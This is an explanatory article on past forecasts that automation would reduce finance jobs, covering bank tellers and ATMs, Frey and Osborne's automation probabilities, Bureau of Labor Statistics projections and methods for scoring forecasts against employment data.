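# Past forecasts that automation would cut finance jobs, and what happened

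## Finance jobs and the machines that were expected to replace them

Since the 1970s, researchers, governments, consultancies and banks have predicted that machines would reduce the number of finance jobs. The machines they had in mind changed over time. Office computers took over record-keeping, cash machines took over part of the counter work in bank branches, electronic trading moved the buying and selling of shares from exchange floors to computer networks, and compliance software took on some of the checking that financial law requires. Forecasters now make similar predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). The older forecasts can now be compared with what happened, and the outcome depends a good deal on which jobs are counted. American banks employ little more than half as many tellers as in 2007, but the finance industry as a whole has more jobs than in 2008.

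### Who works in finance

Employment statistics sort workers by industry and by occupation, and many arguments about automation confuse the two. An industry is a group of workplaces that produce similar things, whatever jobs the people in them do. The finance and insurance industry consists of workplaces that take deposits, lend, issue or trade securities, sell insurance, or support others who do so. It had 6.64 million jobs in October 2026, according to *Finance and Insurance* by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes employment counts and ten-year projections. Banks and other lenders accounted for 2.53 million of those jobs, according to the BLS's *Credit Intermediation and Related Activities*.

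An occupation is a group of workers who do similar work, whichever industry employs them. A programmer at a bank works in the finance industry but not in a finance occupation, and a loan officer at a car dealer has a finance occupation outside the finance industry. Each job consists of tasks, which are single pieces of work such as cashing a cheque.

Bank tellers cash cheques, take deposits, answer questions about accounts and balance their cash drawers at the end of the shift. They also refer customers who might want a loan or a savings product to a colleague.

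Clerks do much of the work in the back office, where staff record, process and settle transactions but do not deal with customers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Clerks*, brokerage clerks write up orders for shares, verify trades, calculate transfer taxes and record daily holdings. Other clerks process insurance applications and cancellations. Some clerks also deal with customers, such as loan clerks, who both prepare documents and interview applicants.

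The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups traders and brokers into a single category, securities, commodities and financial services sales agents. It covers people who trade for investment banks, brokers who advise private investors, investment bankers who arrange mergers, and bank staff who sell financial products. More than half of the people in this category work for banks and other lenders, according to the bureau's *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents*, so the total is a poor guide to how many people trade for a living.

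Loan officers evaluate loan applications and approve them or recommend approval. Insurance underwriters decide whether to cover a risk and at what price. Compliance officers check that an organisation obeys the laws and rules that apply to it. Most compliance officers work outside finance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics places 35 percent of them in government and only 12 percent, roughly 52,000 people, in finance and insurance.

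| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Share working in finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 339,200 | 98% |
| Loan interviewers and clerks | 132,850 (at lenders only) | 86% |
| Securities, commodities and financial services sales agents | 489,570 | 89% |
| Loan officers | 274,330 | 83% |
| Insurance underwriters | 105,420 | 95% |
| Compliance officers | 436,400 | 12% |

The figures for securities agents, loan officers and underwriters come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that leaves out the self-employed. The teller total comes from the bureau's *Tellers*, which uses it as the starting point for a ten-year projection. The shares, except the compliance figure, come from O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, part of an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors.

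### Four technologies and when they spread

Back-office computers store accounts and post entries to them, calculate interest and balances, and print the statements that clerks once prepared by hand or with calculating machines. The best available sign of when these computers spread is the number of people who ran them. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, a review for a US government commission, found 868 computer operators in the whole American economy in 1950 and more than 400,000 in 1980, with computers beginning to matter for employment in the 1960s. The number of people operating the older tabulating machines had fallen to about 3,300 by 1980. These counts cover all industries, so they date the arrival of computers in finance only approximately. Mobile devices and online software now log entries that bookkeepers used to type, as the Bureau of Labor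 Statistics noted in explaining why it expected the number of bookkeepers to fall between 2016 and 2026.

Cash machines, or automated teller machines (ATMs), pay out money and, in later versions, accept deposits. An early one went into service in London in 1967. *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that customers inserted a paper voucher and typed a personal identification number to withdraw only a small sum. Chemical Bank installed the first ATM in the United States in 1969, on Long Island. The number of American machines grew slowly through the 1970s, then reached about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Newer machines can issue debit cards or connect customers by video to a teller elsewhere.

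On a traditional exchange floor, a broker received an order, agreed a price face to face with another broker and reported back. Electronic trading replaces that negotiation with a program that matches orders to buy with orders to sell. The change took decades. Nasdaq, an American market, began showing dealers' prices on screens in 1971, and share trading in London left the exchange floor after the reforms of 1986. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened its electronic futures system in 1992, and its parent company closed most of its remaining futures pits in 2015. Many floor traders moved to desks and screens. Private investors can now make simple share purchases online without a human broker.

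Compliance software typically checks new customers' names against sanctions lists, or scans payments for patterns that suggest money laundering, and alerts staff to investigate. Its origin is the hardest of the four to date, because it developed piecemeal as the law changed. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since a 1970 act of Congress, Congress widened their duties in 2001, and the label "regtech", for regulatory technology, became common only around 2015. The law was adding checks while the software was automating them, so it is difficult to say how many compliance staff banks would have needed without the software.

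### How a task can go while the job stays

Suppose a small lender employs ten loan clerks and ten other people. Each application takes a clerk four hours, one to type in the applicant's details and three to telephone the applicant and check documents. Working 40 hours each, the ten clerks process 100 applications a week. The lender then buys software that does the typing.

The clerk time needed per application, or labour per unit of output, falls from four hours to three. If the lender still receives 100 applications a week, it needs 300 hours of clerks' time instead of 400, or seven and a half clerks instead of ten. Economists call this displacement, the drop in labour needed when a machine takes over tasks and output stays the same. But no clerk spent the whole week typing, so the software has not eliminated any one person's job. Whether the lender cuts jobs depends on what it does with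 the spare hours. If applications rise to 133 a week, all ten clerks are busy again.

If applications then rise to 120, perhaps because the lender has cut its fees, processing them takes 360 hours, or nine clerks. The lender also hires three more loan officers to find and advise the extra borrowers. It now employs 22 people instead of 20, but one fewer clerk. The clerks' staffing ratio (an occupation's share of an industry's workers, or here one firm's) has dropped from 50 percent to 41 percent. The outcome depends largely on how much business a lower price brings in, which economists measure as demand elasticity.

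The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Finance and Insurance* page, as archived in October 2008, listed 591,350 tellers in the industry for 2007 and 6.07 million jobs in total. The current figures are 321,310 tellers for 2025 and 6.64 million jobs for October 2026. Teller jobs fell by 46 percent while total employment in the industry grew by 9 percent, so tellers went from almost one in ten workers to about one in twenty. At that lower share, the industry would have needed about 12 million workers to employ as many tellers as it did in 2007.

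In the same two counts, the number of loan officers fell by 30 percent, while insurance sales agents rose by 48 percent and the mixed category of securities agents rose by 82 percent. The comparison is rough because the industry totals and the occupational counts come from different surveys and years, and statisticians revised part of the industry's definition around 2007. Still, only a very large error would reverse the result for tellers.

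A falling staffing ratio need not mean fewer jobs, either. Hunt and Hunt split the growth of American clerical work between 1972 and 1982 into the parts due to growth of the whole economy, faster growth in some industries than others, and changing staffing ratios. In finance the third part was negative, which they took as evidence that technology was displacing clerks. The other two parts outweighed it by more than six to one, and the number of clerks in finance kept rising. A shrinking share of the workforce therefore accompanied job growth for clerks in the 1970s but a steep decline for tellers after 2007, depending on how fast the ratio fell compared with how fast the industry grew.

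Forecasts also often blur the difference between gross job loss, which counts the jobs employers remove, and net job loss, which subtracts the jobs they add. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Activities* covers a wider group of industries that includes real estate. In the first quarter of 2026, employers in these industries cut 392,000 jobs and added 369,000, a net loss of 23,000. In the quarter before, they cut 372,000 and added 407,000, a net gain of 35,000. A forecaster who predicted that "hundreds of thousands of jobs will go" could claim success in both quarters, though total employment rose in one and fell in the other.

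Employers also keep hiring in shrinking occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall by 44,700, or 13 percent, between 2025 and 2035, but it still expects about 26,800 openings a year as people retire or move to other work.

### Two readings of the record

A popular view is that forecasts of job loss in finance always fail, and the usual evidence is the cash machine. The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, while banks were installing the machines. Conversable Economist gives this account, using data that the economist James Bessen assembled, and contrasts it with a 2011 interview in which President Obama cited the cash machine as an example of technology that lets businesses manage with fewer workers. On this view, automation does displace workers, but growth and new kinds of work absorb them, and there is little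 reason to expect AI to be different.

The other reading is that the forecasts come true late. Its supporters can point out that a few years on, the number of tellers was down by nearly half and official projections showed it falling further. Lewis compares the two views and thinks it remains unclear whether cash machines, and automation more broadly, have harmed tellers' prospects. One difficulty is that the decline may have a different cause from the one the early forecasters had in mind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the falling number of branches to technological change, with customers depositing cheques by phone instead of visiting the counter. Mobile deposit did not exist when banks installed the first cash machines, so if phones caused the decline, it is not obvious that someone who blamed cash machines in 1975 was right.

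Recent job losses have revived the argument. Financial activities, a category that includes real estate, lost 121,000 jobs between May 2025 and July 2026, a little over 1 percent of the total, the news site NOTUS reported in *What's Causing the Financial Industry to Lose So Many Jobs?* (2026). Ryan Young of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the site it stood to reason that AI explained at least some of the fall. Ben Zipperer of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute blamed the rise in interest rates that began in 2022, and argued that if AI were reorganising work on that scale, productivity would be growing much faster. Both explanations fit a fall of this size, and a few quarters of data are not enough to tell them apart.

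Both readings depend largely on the end date chosen, since the forecast seems to have failed if the teller series ends in 2010 but only to have been delayed if it ends in 2025. The claim that it was delayed has another weakness, because a prediction with no date can always be called late instead of wrong. The following sections test both readings against the employment records, starting with what a forecast must specify before anyone can check it.

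## Writing a forecast down so that it can be checked

To audit an old forecast, the auditor first copies it out, before looking up any employment figures. Alongside the predicted change, the auditor records six things: which workers the forecast covers, the country, the base year, the end date, whether the loss is gross or net, and the conditions under which the forecaster expects it. Forecasters often leave some of these out. The auditor can sometimes fill a gap from the surrounding text, but should do so before seeing the outcome, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a reading that makes the forecast look right or wrong.

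### What a missing entry costs

A forecast that "teller jobs will fall" can look like a failure or a clear success, depending on which tellers it means. In 2008 the United States had 338,000 full-time tellers, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a series on the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In 2025 it had 339,200 tellers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures can't show whether online banking reduced teller jobs, because the 2008 figure comes from a household survey of full-time workers only, while the 2025 total includes part-timers. The employer survey, which counts both, shows teller jobs in finance falling by 46 percent between 2007 and 2025.

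The base year can matter just as much. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel 2022), in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, gives 200,200 loan officers for 1999 and 298,200 for 2009. The same employer survey found 274,330 in 2025. That is 37 percent more than in 1999 but 8 percent fewer than in 2009, so a forecast of "fewer loan officers by 2025" that named no base year could be judged either right or wrong.

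A forecast can include a condition, but someone has to be able to tell whether the condition held. In 2023 the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey said that the obstacles to automation he had identified ten years earlier would persist for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs", as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* reported. AI has advanced a good deal since then. Frey's forecast is wrong only if the obstacles gave way without a major breakthrough, but he did not define one, so a defender can always say that it came.

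### Half of all banking jobs, in five to twenty years

In 2017 John Cryan, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that automation would remove a large number of the bank's jobs. Fletcher and Kreps, two academics at the University of Salford, agreed with him. They wrote in *Banking sector will be ground zero for job losses from AI and robotics* that most predictions put the loss at around 50 percent of jobs in the sector over five to 20 years, "depending on who you listen to". In the university's publicity for the article, Kreps gives the figure as his own view, saying that "we could be looking at" the loss of half the jobs in banking.

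The table sets this statement beside the official American projection for tellers.

| Entry | Salford, 2017 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | About half | Down 44,700 (13%) |
| Workers counted | Finance in the article, banking in the publicity | Tellers, full-time and part-time |
| Country | United Kingdom, by implication | United States |
| Base year | 2016, by implication | 2025 (339,200 jobs) |
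| Date | Between 2022 and 2037 | 2035 (294,500 jobs) |
| Gross or net | Unclear | Net |
| Conditions | None given | Customers keep moving online; video kiosks and newer cash machines spread |

The Salford statement's biggest weakness is its time range of five to twenty years. Halving a workforce in five years means shrinking it by about 13 percent a year, while halving it in twenty takes about 3.4 percent a year. The faster decline would be unprecedented in British finance, while the slower one would resemble an ordinary long decline. An auditor can treat the two as separate forecasts. The five-year forecast could be checked in 2022. The twenty-year forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2037, but a steady decline at that pace would have removed about 27 percent of the jobs by 2026, which gives an interim test.

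Choosing which workers to count is also difficult. Fletcher and Kreps used all of British financial services as their base. The sector employed over a million people in 2016, so half would be more than 500,000 jobs. Banks alone employ fewer people, and bank employment could halve while insurers and fund managers kept hiring.

The evidence is mixed on whether the forecast meant gross or net job losses. In *Those pesky robots and no more jobs*, an earlier article about a forecast from the consultancy Deloitte, Fletcher had pointed out that Deloitte's claim depended on the phrase "current jobs" and that new roles would keep appearing. That suggests a gross figure. But in the 2017 article, he and Kreps expected banks to raise profits "with fewer and fewer employees", which describes a net fall. It is also unclear whose forecast this was, because they attribute the 50 percent to unnamed others.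 The most an auditor can do is write out two or three plausible versions, score each one, and report that the original wording is too ambiguous to choose between them.

### Why "at risk of automation" is not an employment forecast

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) contains the best-known estimates in this field. It estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Finance occupations ranked near the top, with estimated probabilities of 0.98 for tellers and loan officers and 0.99 for insurance underwriters.

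They began by sitting down with a group of machine-learning researchers and labelling 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, provided enough data were available, and a 0 otherwise. They then described 702 occupations by nine ratings from the O*NET database, covering things like finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels and gave every occupation a score, *f*, which a standard formula turned into a probability:

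P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 3.9 gives 0.98, the probability for tellers. Frey and Osborne then added up the 2010 employment in all occupations with a probability above 0.7, which came to 47 percent of total employment.

The 0.98 is an estimate of how likely it is that machines could do the whole of a teller's job. It does not predict that 98 percent of tellers, or any other number, will lose their jobs. A forecast of employment would also need to cover how fast banks adopt the machines, what happens to prices and demand, and what other work tellers might do. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They limited the analysis to the jobs that existed in 2010 and to the replacement of workers, and they left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance.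 They gave the period as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Their estimate therefore leaves the date and the conditions on the checklist blank, and it includes no predicted change in employment to score.

The researchers tested how well the model reproduced their own labels, not whether those labels were right. They hid half of the labels, trained the model on the rest, and repeated this a hundred times. On average the model scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that it usually ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled safe. That limit on the test matters for finance because loan officers and underwriters were among the hand-labelled occupations, so their high scores largely repeat the researchers' judgement. The model could overrule a label, as when it gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation although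 the researchers had labelled them safe, but it agreed with the labels for these two finance occupations.

Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt sure about and argued that this reduced bias. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* argues that they should have included the occupations on which experts disagreed, so that the probabilities reflected the disagreement. The objection has merit, because people who share a mistaken idea of what loan officers do will all feel sure about it. A later academic critique, *Methodological implications of using machine learning*, concludes that the method is not robust enough to give reliable results.

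### What happened to the occupations at the top of the list

| Occupation | Probability (2013) | Labelled by hand | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 0.99 | Yes | Up 16.4%, 2013 to 2021 |
| Tellers | 0.98 | No | Down 46%, 2007 to 2025 |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | Yes | Down 8%, 2009 to 2025 |
| Insurance sales agents | 0.92 | No | Up 48%, 2007 to 2025 |

The underwriters' figure comes from *Oops* (2022), a commentary by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. *Oops* gives the growth rate without the underlying counts, which makes the figure hard to extend to 2025. The figures for tellers and insurance sales agents cover only finance and insurance, and three of the four periods begin before 2013. The table is therefore too uneven for fine comparisons, but the outcomes differ widely enough to show that occupations with almost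 the same probability went in opposite directions.

Frey and Osborne did make one claim that can be checked. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the occupations at the top "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". If so, employment should have done worse in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones. ITIF found that it did, slightly, with a correlation of −0.26 between risk score and change in employment. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in employment change between occupations. The ranking is even less useful within finance, because so many finance occupations scored between 0.92 and 0.99.

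Handel's review takes a wider sample of 27 occupations that four prominent works on automation, including Frey and Osborne's, had used as examples of jobs under threat. It compares their growth in 1999 to 2009 with actual growth in 2008 to 2018 and official projections to 2029. If AI and robots had begun to destroy these jobs, the decline should have sped up after 2008, but it did not. Together the 27 occupations grew from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, a rise of 7.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for all occupations. The ones that earlier computers had already affected grew by only 2.7 percent.

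Handel also asked how unusual a very large decline would be. An occupation that loses 47 percent of its jobs in twenty years shrinks by about 27 percent per decade. Of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, 81 lost more than 45 percent of their jobs, and their combined losses came to 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

This is good evidence against the popular reading of the 47 percent figure, that nearly half of all jobs will disappear by about 2030. It is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne, because Handel treats their figure as a forecast of job losses, which they say it was not. It also provides little evidence about bank counter jobs, because his list includes loan officers and personal financial advisors but not tellers or underwriters. His employment counts stop in 2019, before generative AI. The official projection he cites was for the number of loan officers to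 grow by 3.2 percent between 2019 and 2029, which looks optimistic compared with the 2025 count, even though that count leaves out the self-employed.

Frey and Osborne had given their answer before either review appeared. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They had estimated what machines could do, not how quickly machines would take over the work. They defended the 47 percent figure by pointing to farming, which employed over 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. They also responded to rival studies that put the share of jobs exposed to automation at 9 percent (researchers at Mannheim) and 14 percent (the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries). Both rivals used data on individual workers, arguing that people in the same occupation do different things. Frey and Osborne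 replied that it made little sense for the Mannheim model to let a worker's sex and income affect the result, and that the OECD had not shown that differences within occupations were big enough to explain the gap. They added that their own model was better at reproducing hidden labels. But those were the same 70 labels, so the comparison cannot show which figure is closer to real job losses.

The reply is a mostly fair account of what the 2013 paper claimed. But if the study was not a prediction, the fall in tellers is no more evidence for it than the rise in underwriters is evidence against it. Its defenders have also sometimes called it a prediction, which gave readers some encouragement to treat it as a forecast. Frey told the New Statesman that the estimate was the "most methodologically solid prediction out there", and *Robot-proof* (2019), from the Oxford Martin School, where both men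 worked, called it "a startling prediction".

### Famous misses and forgotten successes

The American Action Forum article also retells the story of cash machines and bank tellers, which writers on automation often repeat. Few of them mention credit authorisers, checkers and clerks, who look into applicants' credit histories. By Handel's figures, their number fell 64 percent, from 82,900 in 1999 to 29,980 in 2018. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 0.97 probability of computerisation, though some of the decline had surely happened by then.

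Some early forecasts did well too. Osborne and Frey recall that in 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would reduce routine jobs, and that in 2003 three economists showed that such jobs had been disappearing since 1980. People cite Simon's forecast far less often than the example of the cash machine. He gave no date, so we can check only whether he got the direction right.

Selection bias can make forecasts look much less accurate than they were. Suppose forecasters make twenty predictions, of which ten come true and ten fail. Journalists and economists then retell eight of the failures, because they make good stories, and one of the successes. Anyone who learns about forecasting from these retellings will find that eight out of nine predictions failed, although only half of the original twenty did.

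A fair way to check past forecasts is to choose a complete series before looking at the outcomes, and then score every forecast in it. Handel's tables allow this for official projections for 2008 to 2018. Judging them by a single occupation could mislead. The number of personal financial advisors was projected to grow by 30.1 percent and grew by 30.4 percent, but the number of loan officers was projected to grow by 10.1 percent and fell by 3.5 percent. Across all 26 occupations for which Handel gives both figures, the projections got the direction right in 16 cases and wrong in 10. The projection for the total was much more accurate, at 7.8 percent growth against an actual 7.5 percent, partly because large errors cancelled out.

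Even this series is not a neutral sample, because the writers Handel surveyed chose their examples to illustrate the threat from machines. Anyone checking how well people forecast finance jobs should list every finance occupation in a given set of projections, or every prediction in a given bank's annual outlooks, including the unremarkable ones.

### What forecasters stand to gain

People often dismiss forecasts of job loss by pointing to the forecaster's motives. There is some evidence on this, but only from individual cases.

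According to finews.asia's *John Cryan*, someone at a conference asked Cryan whether robots would take half of Deutsche Bank's nearly 100,000 jobs. "I guess, something like," he answered, then added, "You want a headline I don't know, some big number definitely." Although the questioner had supplied the figure and Cryan had said he did not know, the Salford article opened with his prediction and said he would be proved right very soon.

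Other forecasters had products to sell. *Finance leaders say AI will soon replace half of banking sector's jobs* (McCulloch, 2018) featured Antony Jenkins, a former chief executive of Barclays who by then ran 10x Future Technologies, which builds software for banks. Jenkins knew the industry from the inside and stood to benefit if banks believed they had to automate, but neither fact is enough to judge whether the forecast was good.

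Oxford benefited from the attention Frey and Osborne's work received. The university submitted the work to REF 2021, the national assessment that helps decide how much research money British universities receive, and *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* credits it with having "rekindled a worldwide debate". The Oxford Martin School says the research also led to a programme on the future of work that the bank Citi supported. But both benefits came after 2013, and Frey and Osborne would probably not have included a section on why their figure was not a count of lost jobs if they had wanted to alarm people.

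People also have reasons to play job losses down or blame them on the wrong thing. In 2017 Bloomberg reported that senior people at financial firms were cheerful about automation in public but worried about their staff in private, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bankers Publicly Embracing Robots Are Privately Fearing Job Cuts*. Angel Zhong, a finance academic, argues in RMIT's *Why are banks cutting so many jobs?* that AI is now "largely a scapegoat" for cuts caused by thin margins and the move away from branches. Sceptics have their own commitments too, and ITIF, which mocked the 47 percent figure, has published an article called *All Automation Is Good Automation*.

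These motives pull in opposite directions, so an auditor cannot correct for them by lowering every forecast. Showing that a financial stake makes forecasts worse would require comparing the errors of forecasters with and without one, across a complete series of forecasts. Until then, it is enough to record who made each forecast, whom they worked for and what they were selling, and to score every forecast the same way.

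## Choosing the employment figures and the baseline

To score a forecast, an auditor needs employment figures that cover the same workers as the forecast and a simple baseline forecast to compare it with. Either choice can change the conclusion, so the auditor should make both before calculating anything.

### Four ways to count finance workers

The total of 6.64 million jobs in finance and insurance comes from the payroll survey. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they pay, according to its *Employment Situation Technical Note*. The survey counts jobs, so a person with two employers is counted twice, and it leaves out the self-employed. Once a year BLS corrects the results against the unemployment insurance records that nearly all employers must file, according to its comparison of its surveys. This makes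 the payroll survey the best check on a forecast about an industry, such as "banks will employ fewer people". It can't test a forecast about underwriters, because it doesn't break jobs down by occupation.

Occupational figures come from another employer survey, which takes three years to reach its full sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. The estimates for May 2025 combine six rounds of answers, the oldest from November 2022, according to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*. About a third of the workplaces did not respond, so statisticians estimate their mix of occupations from about ten similar workplaces each. The statisticians update each workplace's total employment but have no newer information on its mix of jobs. If a bank replaced half its tellers with machines in early 2025, its 2023 answer would still show the old staffing ratio.

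Estimates for neighbouring years share four of their six survey rounds, so small changes from one year to the next mean little. *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's labour agency, the EDD, discourages using the survey to follow trends at all. That seems too strict for comparing tellers in 2007 and 2025, since the two estimates share no responses and the number of tellers fell by almost half. But the advice is good for anyone looking for the effects of AI in the last two years of data.

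The household survey interviews people instead of employers. It counts each worker once and includes the self-employed, so it suits forecasts about insurance agents or brokers who work for themselves. But its sample is small, about 60,000 households a month. Total employment has to change by about 600,000 in a month before the bureau treats the change as statistically significant, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey. Estimates for single occupations are even less precise. Roughly one American job in 470 is a teller's, so if each household had one worker, a month's interviews would include about 130 tellers.

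Banks also report their staff numbers to regulators every quarter as full-time equivalents, so two half-time tellers count as one worker. These filings suit forecasts about one bank or banks as a group, but they do not list occupations, and a merger can suddenly increase a bank's reported staff.

| Source | What it counts | Forecasts it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey | Jobs, by industry | "Banks will shed jobs" | No occupations |
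| Occupational survey | Employees, by occupation and industry | "Tellers will disappear" | Slow to show change |
| Household survey | People, including the self-employed | "Fewer people will work as brokers" | Small sample |
| Regulators' filings | Full-time equivalents, by bank | "This bank will halve its staff" | No occupations, distorted by mergers |

### When the categories change

The 1980 Census moved 1.65 million cashiers from clerical work to sales work. Their jobs had not changed, but anyone who compares the published clerical totals for 1970 and 1980 will underestimate the growth of clerical work by that number.

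A change in how an occupation is defined can also look like job losses from automation. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt 2010), a review by a BLS economist, lists 800,060 financial managers in 1996 and 506,347 in 2006. That is a 37 percent fall, although the bureau had projected 18 percent growth. The number of managers of all kinds fell from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006. Wyatt thinks the most likely cause is the survey's switch in 1999 to a classification with a narrower definition of a manager. Anyone who used only the 1996 and 2006 counts to check a forecast that software would replace financial managers would wrongly conclude that it had come true.

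Some counts of bank tellers include new-accounts clerks, who open accounts for customers, and this can also change the result. By Wyatt's figures, the number of tellers rose 11 percent between 1996 and 2006, while the number of new-accounts clerks fell 26 percent. Together the two groups grew 5 percent, less than half the growth in tellers alone.

Statisticians have repeatedly revised the occupational categories. After a revision in 2010, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could not compare 81 of 840 occupations between 2006 and 2016. From 2017 it also merged 21 detailed occupations into broader ones in its published data. For its latest evaluation, BLS converted the old categories into the new ones, using past employment to decide how to split them, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. An auditor can also combine related occupations until the revisions no longer affect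 the comparison, though the result is less informative about each one.

Outsourcing can also reduce the number of finance jobs in the figures, even when no machine has replaced anyone. Suppose a bank closes a call centre and hires an outside company to answer its telephones. If the company's staff are in Ohio, the jobs disappear from the figures for finance but stay in the national total for their occupation; if they are in Manila, the jobs disappear from both. Comparing an occupation's total in finance with its total across all industries will therefore reveal outsourcing within the country, but not work that has gone abroad.

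### Scoring a forecast

Let B be employment in the base year, F the forecast, A the actual number in the target year, and N the number that a naive baseline gives. Three measures cover most of what an auditor needs:

Percent error = 100 × (F − A) / A

Direction is right if F − B and A − B have the same sign

Relative error = |F − A| / |N − A|

A relative error below 1 means the forecast beat the baseline. One common baseline continues the past trend. Another assumes that each occupation keeps its share of all jobs, so every occupation grows as fast as total employment. The auditor should build the baseline only from information available when the forecaster was writing.

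The table applies the measures to two of the bureau's projections for 1996 to 2006, using Wyatt's figures. The baseline is the constant-share rule, under which every occupation grows by 14 percent.

| | Insurance underwriters | Loan officers and counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1996 (B) | 94,625 | 209,035 |
| Projection for 2006 (F) | 100,359 | 267,709 |
| Actual jobs in 2006 (A) | 104,477 | 405,939 |
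| Naive baseline (N) | about 107,900 | about 238,300 |
| Percent error | −3.9% | −34.1% |
| Direction | Right | Right |
| Relative error | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The projection for underwriters was off by only 4 percent, but it was slightly less accurate than the baseline, which assumes that an occupation keeps pace with other jobs. The projection for loan officers was off by a third, but it was more accurate than the baseline. Percent error measures how far wrong a user would have gone by relying on a forecast. Relative error compares the forecast with the baseline to show whether the forecaster knew anything the baseline left out.

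Percent error, measured against actual employment, can be much larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. A forecast that an occupation of 100,000 will vanish, when it stays the same size, has an error of 100 percent, the maximum for a forecast that is too low. A forecast of no change in an occupation that shrinks from 100,000 to 25,000 has an error of 300 percent. Averages of percent error therefore tend to favor pessimistic forecasts.

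The usual measure of error for a set of forecasts is the mean absolute percent error, which averages the sizes of the percent errors and ignores their signs. A weighted version gives large occupations more influence.

### How the bureau makes its projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published job projections since 1960, which makes them the longest series an auditor can score. The bureau first projects the labour force by taking the Census Bureau's population projections for 136 groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplying each by the share of the group it expects to be working or looking for work. It then projects the whole economy and uses an input–output model, which traces what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how many workers each industry would need (*Summary Brief National Employment Projections*, 2020). Finally, it multiplies each industry's total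 by the staffing ratios it expects there, which together form the industry's staffing pattern.

*Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) distinguishes the bureau's projections from forecasts. A forecast predicts what will happen, usually soon, while a projection follows long-run trends under stated assumptions. The bureau assumes, for example, that the economy will be near full employment in the target year, so a recession that year can make a projection wrong even if the bureau judged the technology correctly.

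Technology enters the projections mainly through the staffing patterns, which analysts adjust using their judgement. Under the bureau's guidelines for the 1984 to 1995 projections, analysts were to change an occupation's share of an industry by 5 to 9 percent for a "moderate" change and by 10 to 20 percent for a "significant" one. The bureau expected total employment to grow by 15 percent. An occupation in industries growing at that rate would have to lose more than 13 percent of its share before its employment fell. An analyst could therefore expect machines to have a moderate effect in every industry and still project more jobs. The bureau later decided that its analysts had been too cautious, and for 1994 to 2005 it raised a moderate change to 20 percent and a significant one to 35 percent.

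### How accurate the projections have been

The bureau's review of its projections for 1984 to 1995 covered 348 occupations, and the average error was about 24 percent. The average error was about 12 percent for the 32 occupations with more than half a million workers, and about 29 percent for the 211 with fewer than 100,000. Many finance occupations, such as underwriters and brokerage clerks, have around 100,000 workers or fewer.

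The bureau got the direction right for 72 percent of the 348 occupations. Because 231 of them grew, a forecaster who predicted growth for every occupation would have been right 66 percent of the time. The bureau did better because it correctly projected a decline for 37 of the 117 occupations that shrank. Its projections of decline were usually right, since at most 16 of the occupations it expected to shrink grew instead. A projected decline was therefore worth taking seriously, but the bureau missed most declines, so projected growth was weak evidence that a job was safe.

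The bureau has also overestimated the effect of technology. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, found that it had expected automation to reduce the need for machine operators, fabricators and labourers more than it did. The bureau projected that these workers would account for 1 percent of all new jobs, and they accounted for almost 9 percent. As in the previous review, the main source of error was the staffing patterns, not the industry totals. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, concludes that the bureau often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated its size by a factor of two to three.

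### Whether they beat a simple rule

The two main comparisons with naive baselines had different results. In *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, Stekler and Thomas (2005) found that in most cases the bureau did about as well as someone extending past trends. Wyatt applied many of their methods to the next decade and concluded that the bureau had outperformed the naive models.

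| Projections | Measure | BLS | Best naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000, 174 industries | Weighted average error | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| 1988–2000, 174 industries | Correlation of predicted and actual growth rankings | 0.64 | 0.64 |
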